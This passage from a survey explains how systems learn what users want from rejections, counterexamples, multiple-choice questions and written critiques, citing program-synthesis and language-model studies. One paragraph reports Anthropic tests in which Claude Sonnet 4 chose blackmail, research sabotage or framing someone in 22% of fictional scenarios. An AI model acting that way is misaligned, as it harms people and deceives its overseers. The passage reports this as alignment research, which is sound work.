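The calculation holds only if the user chooses the number of outputs in advance and the producer doesn't change during the test. If she keeps going until she has accepted 100 in a row, even a producer with a 5% rejection rate will eventually succeed, after about 3,400 outputs on average. Testing one rule after another creates a similar problem, because each new rule is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. Angluin's method therefore required 74 acceptances for the first rule and more for each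 later one, although 59 are enough to test a single rule at the same 5% limit.

The bound also covers only the kinds of input in the sample and the faults the user can see. A manager who can't check the figures could accept 100 reports in a row with the wrong figures.

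## Choosing which outputs to show the user

Random checks can easily miss a rare mistake. A producer can find its mistakes sooner by showing the user the cases most likely to expose them. Most methods for choosing these cases come from *program synthesis*, in which software writes a program from a description or examples of what the program should do. The program is a rule in the sense used so far, because it determines the output for every input.

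### Propose, check, add the failing input

A widely used method is *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS. It pairs a producer, which proposes programs, with a checker, which looks for inputs on which they fail. The checker has a *formal specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do, such as a logical formula or a slower program that gives the right answers. The two then work in a loop:

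1. The producer proposes a program that is right on every example it has collected.
2. The checker searches for an input on which the program violates the specification.
3. If the checker finds one, the producer adds that input to its examples and goes back to step 1.
4. If the checker can prove that no such input exists, the program is correct and the loop ends.

*Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) gives the example of a program that should output 1 for points inside a certain rectangle and 0 for all others. The points have whole-number coordinates, and the correct rectangle runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. Suppose the producer knows that (0, 0) is inside and first proposes that every point is. The checker returns (0, 2), one of the four wrongly included points closest to the centre. The top edge must therefore be below 2, but it can't be below 1, because (0, 1) would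 then have been a closer mistake. Three more counterexamples, (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), determine the other edges in the same way.

A checker that returned any mistake, however far out, might begin with (0, 50) and continue with (0, 30). This would take longer, but each counterexample lowers the top edge, which can move down only a finite number of times before it reaches 1. Jha and Seshia proved more generally that if a producer can learn a set of programs from the smallest counterexamples, it can also learn them from arbitrary ones. Their result covers only whether the loop ever reaches the right program, so small counterexamples may still save a great deal of time.

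CEGIS always ends when there are finitely many candidate programs, because each counterexample eliminates at least the program just proposed. When there are infinitely many, it may run forever, and what it can learn may depend on the producer's memory. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) studied a checker that returns only counterexamples smaller than some correct example the producer has already seen. Engineers do something similar when they simulate a system only for as long as its longest known good run. This restriction reduces what the producer can learn if it can store every example. If its memory is fixed, it can no longer learn some sets of programs but can learn others that it couldn't before. A plausible reason for the gain is that the checker uses all past examples, so its replies can contain information that the producer no longer stores.

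For finite sets of programs, Jha and Seshia also give a lower bound on the number of counterexamples. This bound is the *teaching dimension*, the number of examples a helpful teacher would need to single out any program in the set. Suppose a report has to be long once overspending reaches some threshold. A teacher needs at most two examples, one just below the threshold and one at it, whether there are four possible thresholds or 1,024. But with 1,024, an unhelpful checker can force ten mistakes, so the bound can be far too low.

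### A user has no specification to check against

CEGIS works because the checker can already recognize a correct program. It has the whole specification and can often use a *solver*, a program that reasons about all possible inputs at once. A user with an unstated intent has neither. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) notes that a solver can find counterexamples relatively easily, whereas an ordinary user may not clearly understand the full specification and may find the search a heavy burden.

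Writing the specification down first doesn't remove the difficulty, because the specification can be wrong too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated test that checks whether a specification rejects altered outputs found the gap. CEGIS with the original specification could have proposed the empty-list program, accepted it and stopped. As Lahiri argues, only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right.

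### Programs from a few examples

In *programming by example*, the user gives a few inputs with the right outputs, and the system looks for a program that fits them. Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since 2013, works this way. Suppose a user has a column of phone numbers and changes "323-708-7700" to "(323) 708-7700". Her example fits a program that puts brackets around the area code and copies the rest unchanged, but it also fits one that always writes a hyphen between the last two groups of digits. She might want either. For "555.988.0139", the first program gives "(555) 988.0139" and the second gives "(555) 988-0139".

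A single example usually fits many more programs than the one the user wants. According to *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020), a typical system may be able to express up to 10²⁰ programs that fit one example. The system ranks these programs by how likely people are to want them, runs the top one and leaves the user to look for mistakes, which is much harder with ten thousand rows than with ten. Le and colleagues quote John Walkenbach, a writer of Excel textbooks, who warns that many users will look at a few filled cells and assume the rest are right.

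### Where the candidates disagree

The system can help by looking for a *distinguishing input*, an input on which two programs that both fit the examples give different outputs. The number with dots is a distinguishing input for the two phone programs, but "555-988-0139" is not. The system can find one without being told what the user wants, because it only has to compare the programs' outputs.

Jha and Seshia describe a procedure built on this. The producer takes a program that fits the examples and searches for another that also fits, along with an input for which the two give different outputs. The user says what the output should be, which eliminates at least one of the programs, and the producer searches again. When the search finds no other program, only one fits the examples, and a single final check is enough.

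How many candidate programs an answer eliminates depends on whether the user can give the right output or only reject a wrong one. Suppose that, for one phone number, 40 of 100 candidates give one output, 30 give a second, 20 a third and 10 a fourth. Typing the right output leaves at most 40 programs, while only rejecting the most common output leaves 60. Le and colleagues note that a rejection alone eliminates at most one group of programs that share an output. It eliminates nothing if no candidate produces the rejected output.

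Most tasks have many distinguishing inputs, so the system has to choose among them. Finding the best complete plan of questions is computationally hard, so Tiwari and colleagues choose one question at a time, asking for the output that the system is least able to predict. The program the user wants determines her answer, so the answer removes as much uncertainty about the program as the system had about the answer.

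The table shows two inputs from their paper and what three equally likely programs would output for each. The last two columns give the average information gained from the user's answer.

| Input | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Bits if she gives the output | Bits if she says yes or no to one output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| foo1bar11baz | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| fooabar-1baz | a | 1 | −1 | 1.58 | 0.92 |

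Suppose three candidate programs remain. Two of them give the same output on the first input, and all three give different outputs on the second. If the user types the correct output, the system should show the second input, because any of the three answers identifies the program. If the user only accepts or rejects a proposed output, the two inputs are equally informative, because each response can only separate one program from the other two. A system that only asks users to accept or reject outputs therefore gains less from an input on which every candidate behaves differently.

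Le and colleagues also consider the ranking. For each possible answer to a question, their system finds the highest-ranked program that the answer would not rule out. The question's score is the lowest of these ranks, so a question scores well when every answer leaves a program that people might plausibly want. The system stops asking when the best score falls below a threshold.

They tested this on 457 text tasks with simulated users, who always answered correctly. The system stopped with a wrong program in only two tasks. In 342 it asked no unnecessary questions, and in the remaining 113 it asked one to four. They also compared the number of rows the user had to read with the number she would have read by going down the column until she found a mistake. The questions reduced the number in 113 tasks, increased it in 71 and made no difference in 273. Most of these tasks were easy, so there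 was often little reading to save.

### Rejecting one piece at a time

A system can also ask about part of a program. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Synthesizing Queries via Interactive Sketching*, built a tool for querying a database whose layout the user doesn't know. The user writes a *sketch*, a query with holes in place of the unknown tables and columns. She can add hints, for example that the author column probably contains someone called Church. The tool then proposes a way to fill one hole and shows her the first few rows of the relevant table, and she accepts or rejects the proposal.

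If the user accepts a proposal, it becomes part of the sketch. If she rejects it, the sketch doesn't change, but the tool stores the proposal and excludes every program that contains it, so one rejection can eliminate many programs. The test database has 16 tables. If a query combined five of them in order, and any table could fill any position, there would be 1,048,576 combinations. A user who could only reject whole combinations might need to reject all but one, but judging one position at a time would take at most 15 rejections per position, or 75 in total.

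The tool is guaranteed to find the right query if filling the holes in the user's sketch can produce it and she answers every question correctly. Under these conditions, the number of questions grows only polynomially with the size of the query. Bastani and colleagues assume that she can recognize the right query even though she couldn't have written it. This is the "I'll know it when I see it" assumption again, but applied to pieces small enough to check against a few rows of data.

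With correct answers, the tool needed fewer than 30 questions for 39 of the 40 queries. Without the hints, it ran out of time or reached its limit of 50 questions for 27 of them, so the guarantee alone doesn't keep the number of questions reasonable.

### Rejecting a test

People who ask a language model for code usually describe what they want in a sentence, and the model writes a program that looks plausible. Lahiri and others developed TiCoder, which has the model write several programs and some tests. Each test pairs an input with the output the program should return. TiCoder looks for tests that some of the programs pass and others fail, then asks the user whether each test is right. The user can answer "yes", "no" or "undefined".

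In Lahiri's example, the user's request is "Find the shared elements from two lists." In the first test, the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3], and the user says yes. In the second, [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2], and she says no. Here is what four possible programs would return.

| What the program returns | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Each shared element once | [2, 3] | [2] |
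| Each shared element as often as both lists contain it | [2, 3] | [2, 2] |
| Every copy in the first list of a shared element | [2, 3] | [2, 2] |
| Only elements that appear exactly once in each list | [2, 3] | [ ] |

Her yes to the first test eliminates none of them. Her no to the second eliminates both programs that keep duplicates, but leaves open whether the answer should be [2] or an empty list. If the model had written only the first two programs, the rejection would have identified the one she wanted. With all four, TiCoder needs to ask once more. The last program is a plausible reading, since Lahiri shows that "remove duplicates" has the same ambiguity. Some people mean that any number appearing twice should be removed altogether.

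Lahiri also reports a study in which 15 professional developers judged whether AI-generated code was correct. Their judgments were right 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. They also reported less mental effort with TiCoder, and most preferred using it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, where programs are usually short and the right behaviour is easy to state. But it suggests that judging one concrete test is much easier than judging a whole program.

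### Choosing between behaviours

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) replaces individual examples with multiple-choice questions. Its tool, Socrates, starts with a finite set of programs that fit the user's first examples. It looks for a situation in which as many pairs of programs as possible behave differently, while keeping the description simple. It then sorts the programs by what they would do in that situation and merges them into at most four groups of similar size. Each group becomes one answer, which a language model puts into plain English.

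In their example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She edits one photo to show what she means, but in that photo she is also the only person smiling, the only blonde and the person furthest left. Socrates then asks her which faces should stay unblurred in another, imagined photo. In this one, Alice is blonde and smiling but not furthest left, person X is smiling and furthest left but not blonde, and person Y is blonde but neither smiling nor furthest left.

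| Alice's answer | Program that remains |
|---|---|
| Only Alice | Blur everyone except Alice |
| Alice and X | Blur everyone who isn't smiling |
| Alice and Y | Blur everyone who isn't blonde |
| None of the above | Blur everyone except the leftmost person |

One answer identifies the program. If Alice could only reject edited versions of this photo one at a time, she might need three rejections.

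Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks involving tables, structured data files and photos. When the simulated answers were always correct, Socrates found the right program for every task. Two earlier methods succeeded on about 77% of the table and data-file tasks, and a third on 85.5% of the photo tasks. Most of the failures happened because the earlier methods compared programs only on a fixed set of inputs, and two programs can produce the same outputs on all of those inputs but different outputs on others.

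Eighteen computer science students then answered questions from Socrates and from the earlier methods, which ask for the right output on a specific input. They answered 88.5% of Socrates' multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64.1% of the earlier methods' questions. The gap was smallest for tables (93.8% against 86.7%) and largest for the photo tasks, where labelling a real picture meant finding every relevant person or object in it. Multiple-choice questions took 48 seconds on average and the others 56, but the difference was statistically significant only for tables.

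### When every candidate makes the same mistake

The guarantee for Socrates has the same kind of conditions as the one for sketches. The right program must be among the candidates, and the user must answer correctly. The researchers ensured both conditions in the 157 tasks. If the right program is missing, good questions only make the system reach a wrong program sooner.

Choosing questions by disagreement also makes this kind of failure hard to notice. Tiwari and colleagues give the example of a column of lengths in which the user has changed "12 in" to "12". The column also contains "30 cm", which nearly every program that fits the example will turn into "30", so the system detects no uncertainty and does not ask about it. If the user wants all the lengths in inches, the right output is 11.8, and those programs are all wrong. Showing her this row would reveal the problem, but a system that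 ranks rows by disagreement puts it last.

Their remedy is to group the inputs by form, so that centimetres and inches fall into different groups, and show the user one input from each group. They tested several ways of choosing inputs on 791 tasks whose correct outputs were already known. A question counts as unnecessary here if the system's current program was already right on the input it asked about.

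| Inputs the system considers | Unnecessary questions | Times it stopped with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| A large random sample | 5,082 | 3 |
| Some from each group, by form of input and output | 783 | 139 |
| Some from each group, by form of output only | 276 | 193 |

The random sample often included every input in the task, so the system missed very few mistakes, but it asked more than six unnecessary questions per task. Grouping reduced the unnecessary questions to about one or fewer per task but let more mistakes through. Variety among the programs also mattered, because varied candidates are less likely to share a mistake. When the system compared only its highest-ranked programs, it stopped too early 42 times, and adding randomly chosen programs reduced this to 3. Shared mistakes could be a weakness for systems like TiCoder, because programs from one language model may all rest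 on the same misreading of the request.

It can also help to ask about a case on which all the candidates agree. Le and colleagues did this for a tool that splits the lines of a log file into fields. When only one way of splitting a line fits the user's example, the tool shows her all the resulting split points and asks whether they are right. If she accepts them, she doesn't have to mark each point separately. If she rejects them, no program available to the tool can do what she wants, and it can report this instead of continuing to search. Over 77 files, alternating these questions with the user's own examples reduced the average number of inputs she had to give from 8.8 to 7.0.

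If the program Alice wants isn't among the four candidates, multiple-choice questions may not reveal this. She may well choose "none of the above", and Socrates would then conclude that she wants to keep the leftmost face. Once only one program remains, showing her its outputs on randomly drawn inputs is a more reliable check, because the candidates didn't influence which inputs she sees.

### When the user answers wrongly

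A wrong answer eliminates the program the user wants, and efficient questioning makes the mistake hard to detect. With 16 candidates and four yes-or-no questions that each halve the set, every possible series of answers leads to exactly one program. If the user gets only the second question wrong, the process still ends with one program and no contradiction. A contradiction could appear only if the user were asked extra questions.

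Socrates needed between four and six questions per task on average. If each answer independently has an 88.5% chance of being right, as in the student study, all four answers to a four-question task will be right 61% of the time. At 64.1%, the figure for the older kind of question, all four will be right 17% of the time. The perfect score on 157 tasks is therefore weak evidence of how often real users would end up with the right program.

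Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise the 61% to 86%, but only if the mistakes are independent, and some evidence suggests that they aren't. When Bastani and colleagues gave ten people the same nine questions about a sketch, 93% of the answers were correct, and the six or so mistakes all came from three people. Ten people are too few to be sure, but someone who has misunderstood a question will probably give the same wrong answer again. Asking about the same difference with another example would be a better test than repeating the question.

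Some of the questions that look most informative are ones the user can't answer. Suppose half of the candidate rules take the figures in the manager's report from last year's staff records, and half take them from the current ones. Two drafts that differ only in their figures split the candidates evenly, so a system that looks for disagreement will tend to show her both. If she has never seen the records, she can only guess, and the system will eliminate half of the rules based on that guess. Letting her answer "I don't know" would prevent this, but both halves would remain until someone checked the records.

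## Rejections that come with reasons

A user who rejects a draft can often say something about what is wrong with it, and a short remark can make many further drafts unnecessary. The remark can also mislead the producer, because people sometimes misjudge why they dislike an output.

### Four kinds of feedback on the same mistake

Suppose a producer has to find the one correct five-step method for calculating staff costs, with ten options at each step. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible methods. Xu and colleagues worked out how the difficulty of such a task grows with the number of steps, L, and the number of options per step, S, for four kinds of feedback.

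| What the reviewer says | How difficulty grows | With S = 10 and L = 5 | Most rejections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole method is right | S^L | 100,000 | 99,999 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 | 45 |
| What the first wrong step should be | L | 5 | 5 |
| What all the steps should be | constant | constant | 1 |

The middle columns leave out constant factors, while the last column gives the actual number of rejections. If the reviewer names the first wrong step, the producer can work out the steps in order. Each step takes at most nine rejections, because ruling out nine of the ten options leaves the right one. A manager who can't say what she wants can't give the last kind of feedback, and may be able to give the third kind for only some steps.

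The result depends on three assumptions. The truth must be among the hypotheses the producer considers. The producer must understand the feedback at least well enough to tell when a remark contradicts a hypothesis. And the feedback must be unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits the reviewer's remarks better than the true one. The reviewer can make occasional mistakes, but a manager who always says "too long" when she dislikes the tone would violate this last assumption.

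In one example, a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the producer calls heads. The reply "miss" is possible under all three hypotheses, so it eliminates none of them. If the reviewer adds that the coin seems to favour tails, the producer can drop 0.5.

Their measure of difficulty, the *transfer eluder dimension*, is roughly the length of the longest series of outputs in which, at every step, feedback on the earlier outputs doesn't determine how good the next one is. It is infinite when the feedback has nothing to do with the task. It can also be infinite for an easy task, such as when the reviewer states the best output but reveals nothing about how good the others are.

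Xu and colleagues also built HELiX, a method in which a language model writes several hypotheses that fit the feedback so far, and an output for each. The model then scores every output under every hypothesis. If one output is best under all of them, HELiX uses it. Otherwise it tries the output with the highest score under any one hypothesis. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, HELiX generally scored higher than the same model working from one hypothesis at a time.

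### "Like this, but cheaper"

Recommender systems accepted reasons for rejections long before language models did. A *critiquing recommender* shows one item, such as a restaurant, and lets the user reply "like this, but cheaper". If 63 restaurants differ only in price, finding the right one can take 62 rejections without reasons. If the user can say "cheaper" or "more expensive", the system can show the middle-priced restaurant each time and discard half of those remaining, so it needs at most five rejections.

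The words "like this" also imply that the user was happy with the rest. But the system can't tell from them which other features she would give up for a lower price. A cheaper restaurant might be further away, and she may not know whether she minds until the system offers her one.

In *feature feedback*, the user compares two items. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version in which the producer labels a new item and explains the choice by pointing to an earlier item with the same label. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it and names a feature that the new item has and the earlier one lacks. For example, a system might put a legal settlement in the main part of the budget because it resembles the audit fee, which went there. The manager replies that the settlement belongs in the confidential appendix because, unlike the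 audit fee, it names an employee. The system then narrows its rule so that items like the audit fee go in the main part unless they name an employee.

Suppose the items fall into m groups, each with a single label, and one feature is enough to separate any two groups with different labels. The producer then makes at most about m² mistakes, because it may need a rule for each group, and each rule has to separate its group from up to m − 1 others. With five groups, that is about 25 mistakes, however many features the items have. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) proved in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* that no method can improve on this rate of growth in general.

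The advantage of naming features over giving labels alone can be unlimited. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) defines a counterpart to the Littlestone dimension for this kind of feedback. It also presents a problem in which the producer makes at most one mistake if the user names features, while an opponent who gives only the right labels can force any number of mistakes.

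### Whether language models use the reasons they get

These results assume a producer that eliminates every rule a remark contradicts. Language models don't keep an explicit list of rules, so experiments are needed to find out how much a reason helps them.

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on reasoning problems, rewarding only right answers, until it stopped improving. It still got 29% of its training problems wrong in all four attempts. The researchers then gave it feedback on those failures and asked it to try again.

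| Feedback on a failed answer | Valid corrections | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| "Incorrect", with the right final answer | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| A step-by-step critique written by a model | 36.5% | 55.4% |

Knowing the final answer made no real difference. The final answer is much less informative than the last kind of feedback in the theory, which shows every step. The critiques helped a lot, even though only about 60% of them were valid.

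A producer can also ignore a good reason. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten further attempts at problems they had got wrong. Another model, which could see the right answer and often a full solution, explained their mistakes without revealing the answer. These explanations helped more than just saying the answer was wrong. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, one model reached 73.3% with explanations and about 47% without. But every model levelled off below the score it would have reached by using all the feedback. On the competition problems, even the best models remained 15 to 25 percentage points short of that score.

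The researchers found that most of the remaining errors came from models failing to apply clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after being told these were wrong. Crossing out each rejected option would have been enough to solve any four-option question by the fourth attempt. When the researchers made the models' answers more random and excluded earlier wrong answers, scores rose but still fell short. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the gap may have changed.

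A developer can also use the reasons to train the model, so that users don't have to repeat them. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, collected programs that failed their tests and asked people to explain the faults. One program added up every number in a list instead of every other number, and the comment explained how to skip alternate numbers. A second model rewrote each program using its comment. The researchers kept the rewrites that passed the tests and trained the original model on them. Its success rate on new problems rose to 36%, compared with 22% after training on the benchmark's own solutions.

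In this method, a rewrite that follows a mistaken comment will usually fail the tests, so the model isn't trained on it. There are no such tests for a manager's report, and if she judges the rewrites herself, any fault she can't see will end up in the training data.

### When the critic applies a written standard

People can write only so many critiques, so developers began to have models write them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this approach at the AI company Anthropic to make a model less harmful. The first stage of their training worked as follows:

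1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful content.
2. The model criticizes its answer according to one of 16 written principles, which the system picks at random.
3. The model rewrites the answer in response to the critique.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made four revisions.
5. The researchers train a model on the revisions from every round, along with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

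In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and the model recommends an app. The critique is that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and the revised answer advises against it. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and the researchers used its choices as a training signal.

They scored the revisions with models trained on human judgments. The harmlessness score rose with each revision, while the helpfulness score fell. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content and that the benefit of later ones was less obvious. They also warn that higher scores are less reliable.

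The critic in this loop compares each answer with a principle and has no information about whether the person who wrote the prompt got what they wanted. Repeated revision therefore moves the answers towards the written standard. That was the purpose for the Wi-Fi request, so a lower helpfulness score there is not a failure. But the loop would work the same way on an ordinary request. If a company's style guide calls for short, plain reports, a few rounds of critique could make any report short and plain, but the totals by department would still be missing if the guide doesn't mention them. A manager who wrote the guide herself would get closer to what she wants, but only to the extent that she had been able to put it into words.

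### Explaining the standard

A list of principles also leaves the model to guess what to do in cases its writers didn't foresee. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the standalone principles in its constitution for Claude models with explanations of why it wants certain behaviour. One principle of the older kind told the model to choose the response that was least racist or sexist (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic argues that a model needs to understand the reasons to exercise good judgment in new situations, though the company keeps firm rules for a few especially dangerous kinds of request. Claude models use the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, but Anthropic acknowledges that a model's behaviour may not match it.

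A standard that comes with reasons still reflects what its writer wants. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes the constitution as an attempt to instil the values Anthropic wants Claude to follow by discussing the rationale for them.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, also from Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found evidence that reasons generalize better than examples. They tested models in fictional situations where blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime would help the model achieve its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

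The researchers then tried training data that looked much less like the tests. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. This worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times as large, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. To produce the data, a model reviewed each piece of advice against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the advice to fit. Without that rewrite, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, which suggests most of the benefit came from revising against the explained standard.

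The comparison between 15% and 3% probably overstates the benefit of giving reasons somewhat. The researchers tried several instructions for producing the reasoned examples and reported the best result on the same tests. The reasoned answers may also have been better in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues found that combining reasons with demonstrations seemed to work best, so they don't recommend giving up examples.

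If the finding carries over to individual users, a producer should gain more from hearing that the board members skim than from having another long draft rejected. That reason would also apply to tables, headings and next year's budget. But these experiments tested only how well a model absorbs a standard that someone has already written, not whether it can work out an unwritten one from a user's scattered remarks.

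### Revising again and again

A model can also criticize its own work without a written standard or a user. *Self-Refine*, a 2023 method, has a model comment on its output and then rewrite it. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) reports that Self-Refine improved results by 5 to 40 percentage points across a range of tasks. It also cites 2024 work in which asking a model "Are you sure?" made its answers less accurate.

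Self-criticism can help when a model is better at spotting a fault than at avoiding it. But it adds no information about the user, so repeating it doesn't narrow the set of candidate rules for what this manager wants. A model rereading its report may notice an arithmetic error or a clumsy sentence, but it can't discover that the board wants totals by department unless the request already suggests it.

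Javaji and colleagues studied repeated requests for improvement. Four models answered 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, coding and mathematics, then revised every answer 11 times. Some instructions were vague, such as "improve it" or "refine it", and others were specific, such as requests for faster code, a more practical idea or more detail in each step of a proof.

In mathematics, specific feedback helped Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, only when it pointed towards something the answer needed. By the last turn, the model was right about 82% of the time when told to elaborate on each step, compared with 34% for "improve it" and 44% for "make it better". When asked for an alternative method, which is also a specific instruction, it was right no more than 22% of the time.

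When the task was to generate ideas, specific instructions mostly produced the requested quality but sometimes weakened another. Requests for novelty made ideas more original in the early turns but less feasible in later ones.

Coding went badly under both kinds of instruction. The stronger models did best on their first attempt, and one passed the tests 90% of the time. Their success rates often fell close to zero by the fourth turn, and under vague instructions one model's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. The study's design explains some of this. The models saw only their previous answer and the new instruction, so they lost the original problem after the first turn. They were also told to change their code whether or not it was right. When 90% of programs already work, "improve it" is in effect a false rejection for most of them. Users in an ordinary chat, where the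 model can still see the request, should expect less damage, but they have the same reason to stop asking for changes once the output is right.

### When the stated reason is wrong

A false reason can do more harm than no reason. Suppose the manager who wants a short, plain report with correct figures sees a draft that is short and correct but formal. The stiff phrasing makes it hard to follow, so she thinks it needs more explanation and says it is too short. A bare rejection would have eliminated one wrong kind of draft and left seven. A producer that acts on her reason eliminates all four short kinds, including the one she wants. It can then offer her the four long kinds in turn, and the error will become apparent only after she has rejected them all and no kinds are left.

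The producer can protect itself by trusting the verdict more than the reason. Suppose it treats the rejection as certain but assumes only that she is four times as likely to say "too short" when the length is wrong as when it isn't. If the seven remaining kinds were equally likely before her remark, each long kind now has probability 4/19, or 21%, and each short kind 1/19, or 5%. The producer will still try long drafts first, but the right kind remains a candidate and becomes more likely with each long draft she rejects.

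Dasgupta and Sabato give a comparable method for feature feedback that allows for exceptions, such as a penguin or a platypus, for which the user's labels or features may not follow the general pattern. Their method narrows a rule only after the user has named the same feature more often than exceptions alone could explain, and it deletes rules that collect too many conditions. With m groups and at most k exceptions, of which at most s lead the user to name the same misleading feature for the same rule, it makes at most (m + k) × ((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2) mistakes. For five groups, the limit is 30 with no exceptions and 168 with three that all mislead in the same way. Sabato (2022) later lowered the limit in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, so that it grows in proportion to the number of exceptions rather than to its square.

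These guarantees depend on the groups having a simple structure. Bar Oz and colleagues proved that for some other problems, no method can guarantee an error rate close to the best rule's once the user makes mistakes, even if the problem would be easy with a perfect user. With labels alone, by contrast, a problem that can be learned from perfect labels in a limited number of mistakes remains learnable when some labels are wrong. Richer feedback therefore helps the producer more when the user is accurate, but it can also make the user's mistakes more harmful.

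The critiques in Constitutional AI were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful anyway. For large models, Bai and colleagues found that skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made no noticeable difference. The model probably knew enough about harmful content to fix the answer when told to, even if the critique was wrong. A wrong reason should do more damage when the producer doesn't already know what the user wants. An improved output is also weak evidence that the reason was right.

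Some false reasons are easy to catch. If the manager says that this report contains jargon and the last one didn't, the producer can check the last one. A reason that is true but incomplete is harder to detect. When she says a report is too long, she may want a short one only while spending is within budget, and need more detail next quarter when costs go over. The report may also have a second fault that she didn't mention because the length was more obvious. The producer can test her reason by changing only what she complained about. If she rejects a shorter draft in the same tone, length was not the whole problem. If she accepts it, the producer still has to find out whether she will want a short report next quarter.

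## Training a model on what was rejected

A developer can also train the model to give the rejected outputs less often. In some experiments, models improved a great deal this way without training on any good outputs. Whether the same method could teach a model what a user wants depends on which outputs gain the probability that the rejected ones lose.

### Where the probability goes

A language model gives every possible output a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1, so making one output less likely makes others more likely. Suppose a model answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and only B is right. If training removes A and rescales the rest, B rises to 0.3/0.5 = 60% and C to 40%. Removing C as well leaves only B, so the model is now always right even though nobody has shown it the right answer.

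Rejecting A gives no information about which of B and C is right. B is still one and a half times as likely as C. That ratio comes from the model's *prior*, the probabilities it had before any rejections.

The prior matters most when the right answer, B, starts near zero. If A starts at 50%, C at 49.9% and B at 0.1%, removing A raises B to only 0.2%. Removing C as well would leave only B, but a real model has far more than three possible answers. If B starts at one in a million, it reaches 50% only after the user has rejected answers that together had 99.9998% of the original probability. This could take two rejections or nearly a million, depending on how many wrong answers share that probability. If B starts at exactly zero, rescaling never raises it.

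In *The Cringe Loss*, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) used the prior explicitly. For each word in a rejected output, their method picks one of the model's most likely alternatives and trains the model to score that alternative above the rejected word. If A, B and C were single words, the method would replace A with B 60% of the time and with C, which is also wrong, 40%. They also trained the model on good examples, which would help correct such mistakes.

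Most methods lower a rejected answer's probability gradually. The model gives each answer a score, and the answer's probability is proportional to exp(score). In a simple version, a penalty lowers the rejected answer's score by 1 − p, where p is its probability, and raises every other answer's score by that answer's own probability. The developer multiplies these changes by a step size, which is 1 here. One penalty on A lowers it from 50% to about 31.8%, while B rises from 30% to 42.5% and C from 20% to 25.6%. B gains slightly more than it would if B and C kept the same ratio, because the likelier answer's score rises more.

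### Penalizing wrong answers in mathematics

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can learn from its wrong answers alone. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The models tried each problem eight times, and a program checked the final answers. One version of the training, which the researchers call *negative sample reinforcement*, only penalized wrong answers, and another only rewarded right ones. They compared both versions with PPO and GRPO, two standard methods that use both right and wrong answers.

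The main measure was Pass@k, the percentage of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new MATH problems and on AIME 2025, a harder competition.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 16 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME, k = 1 | AIME, k = 16 | AIME, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 26.6 | 43.3 |
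| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |

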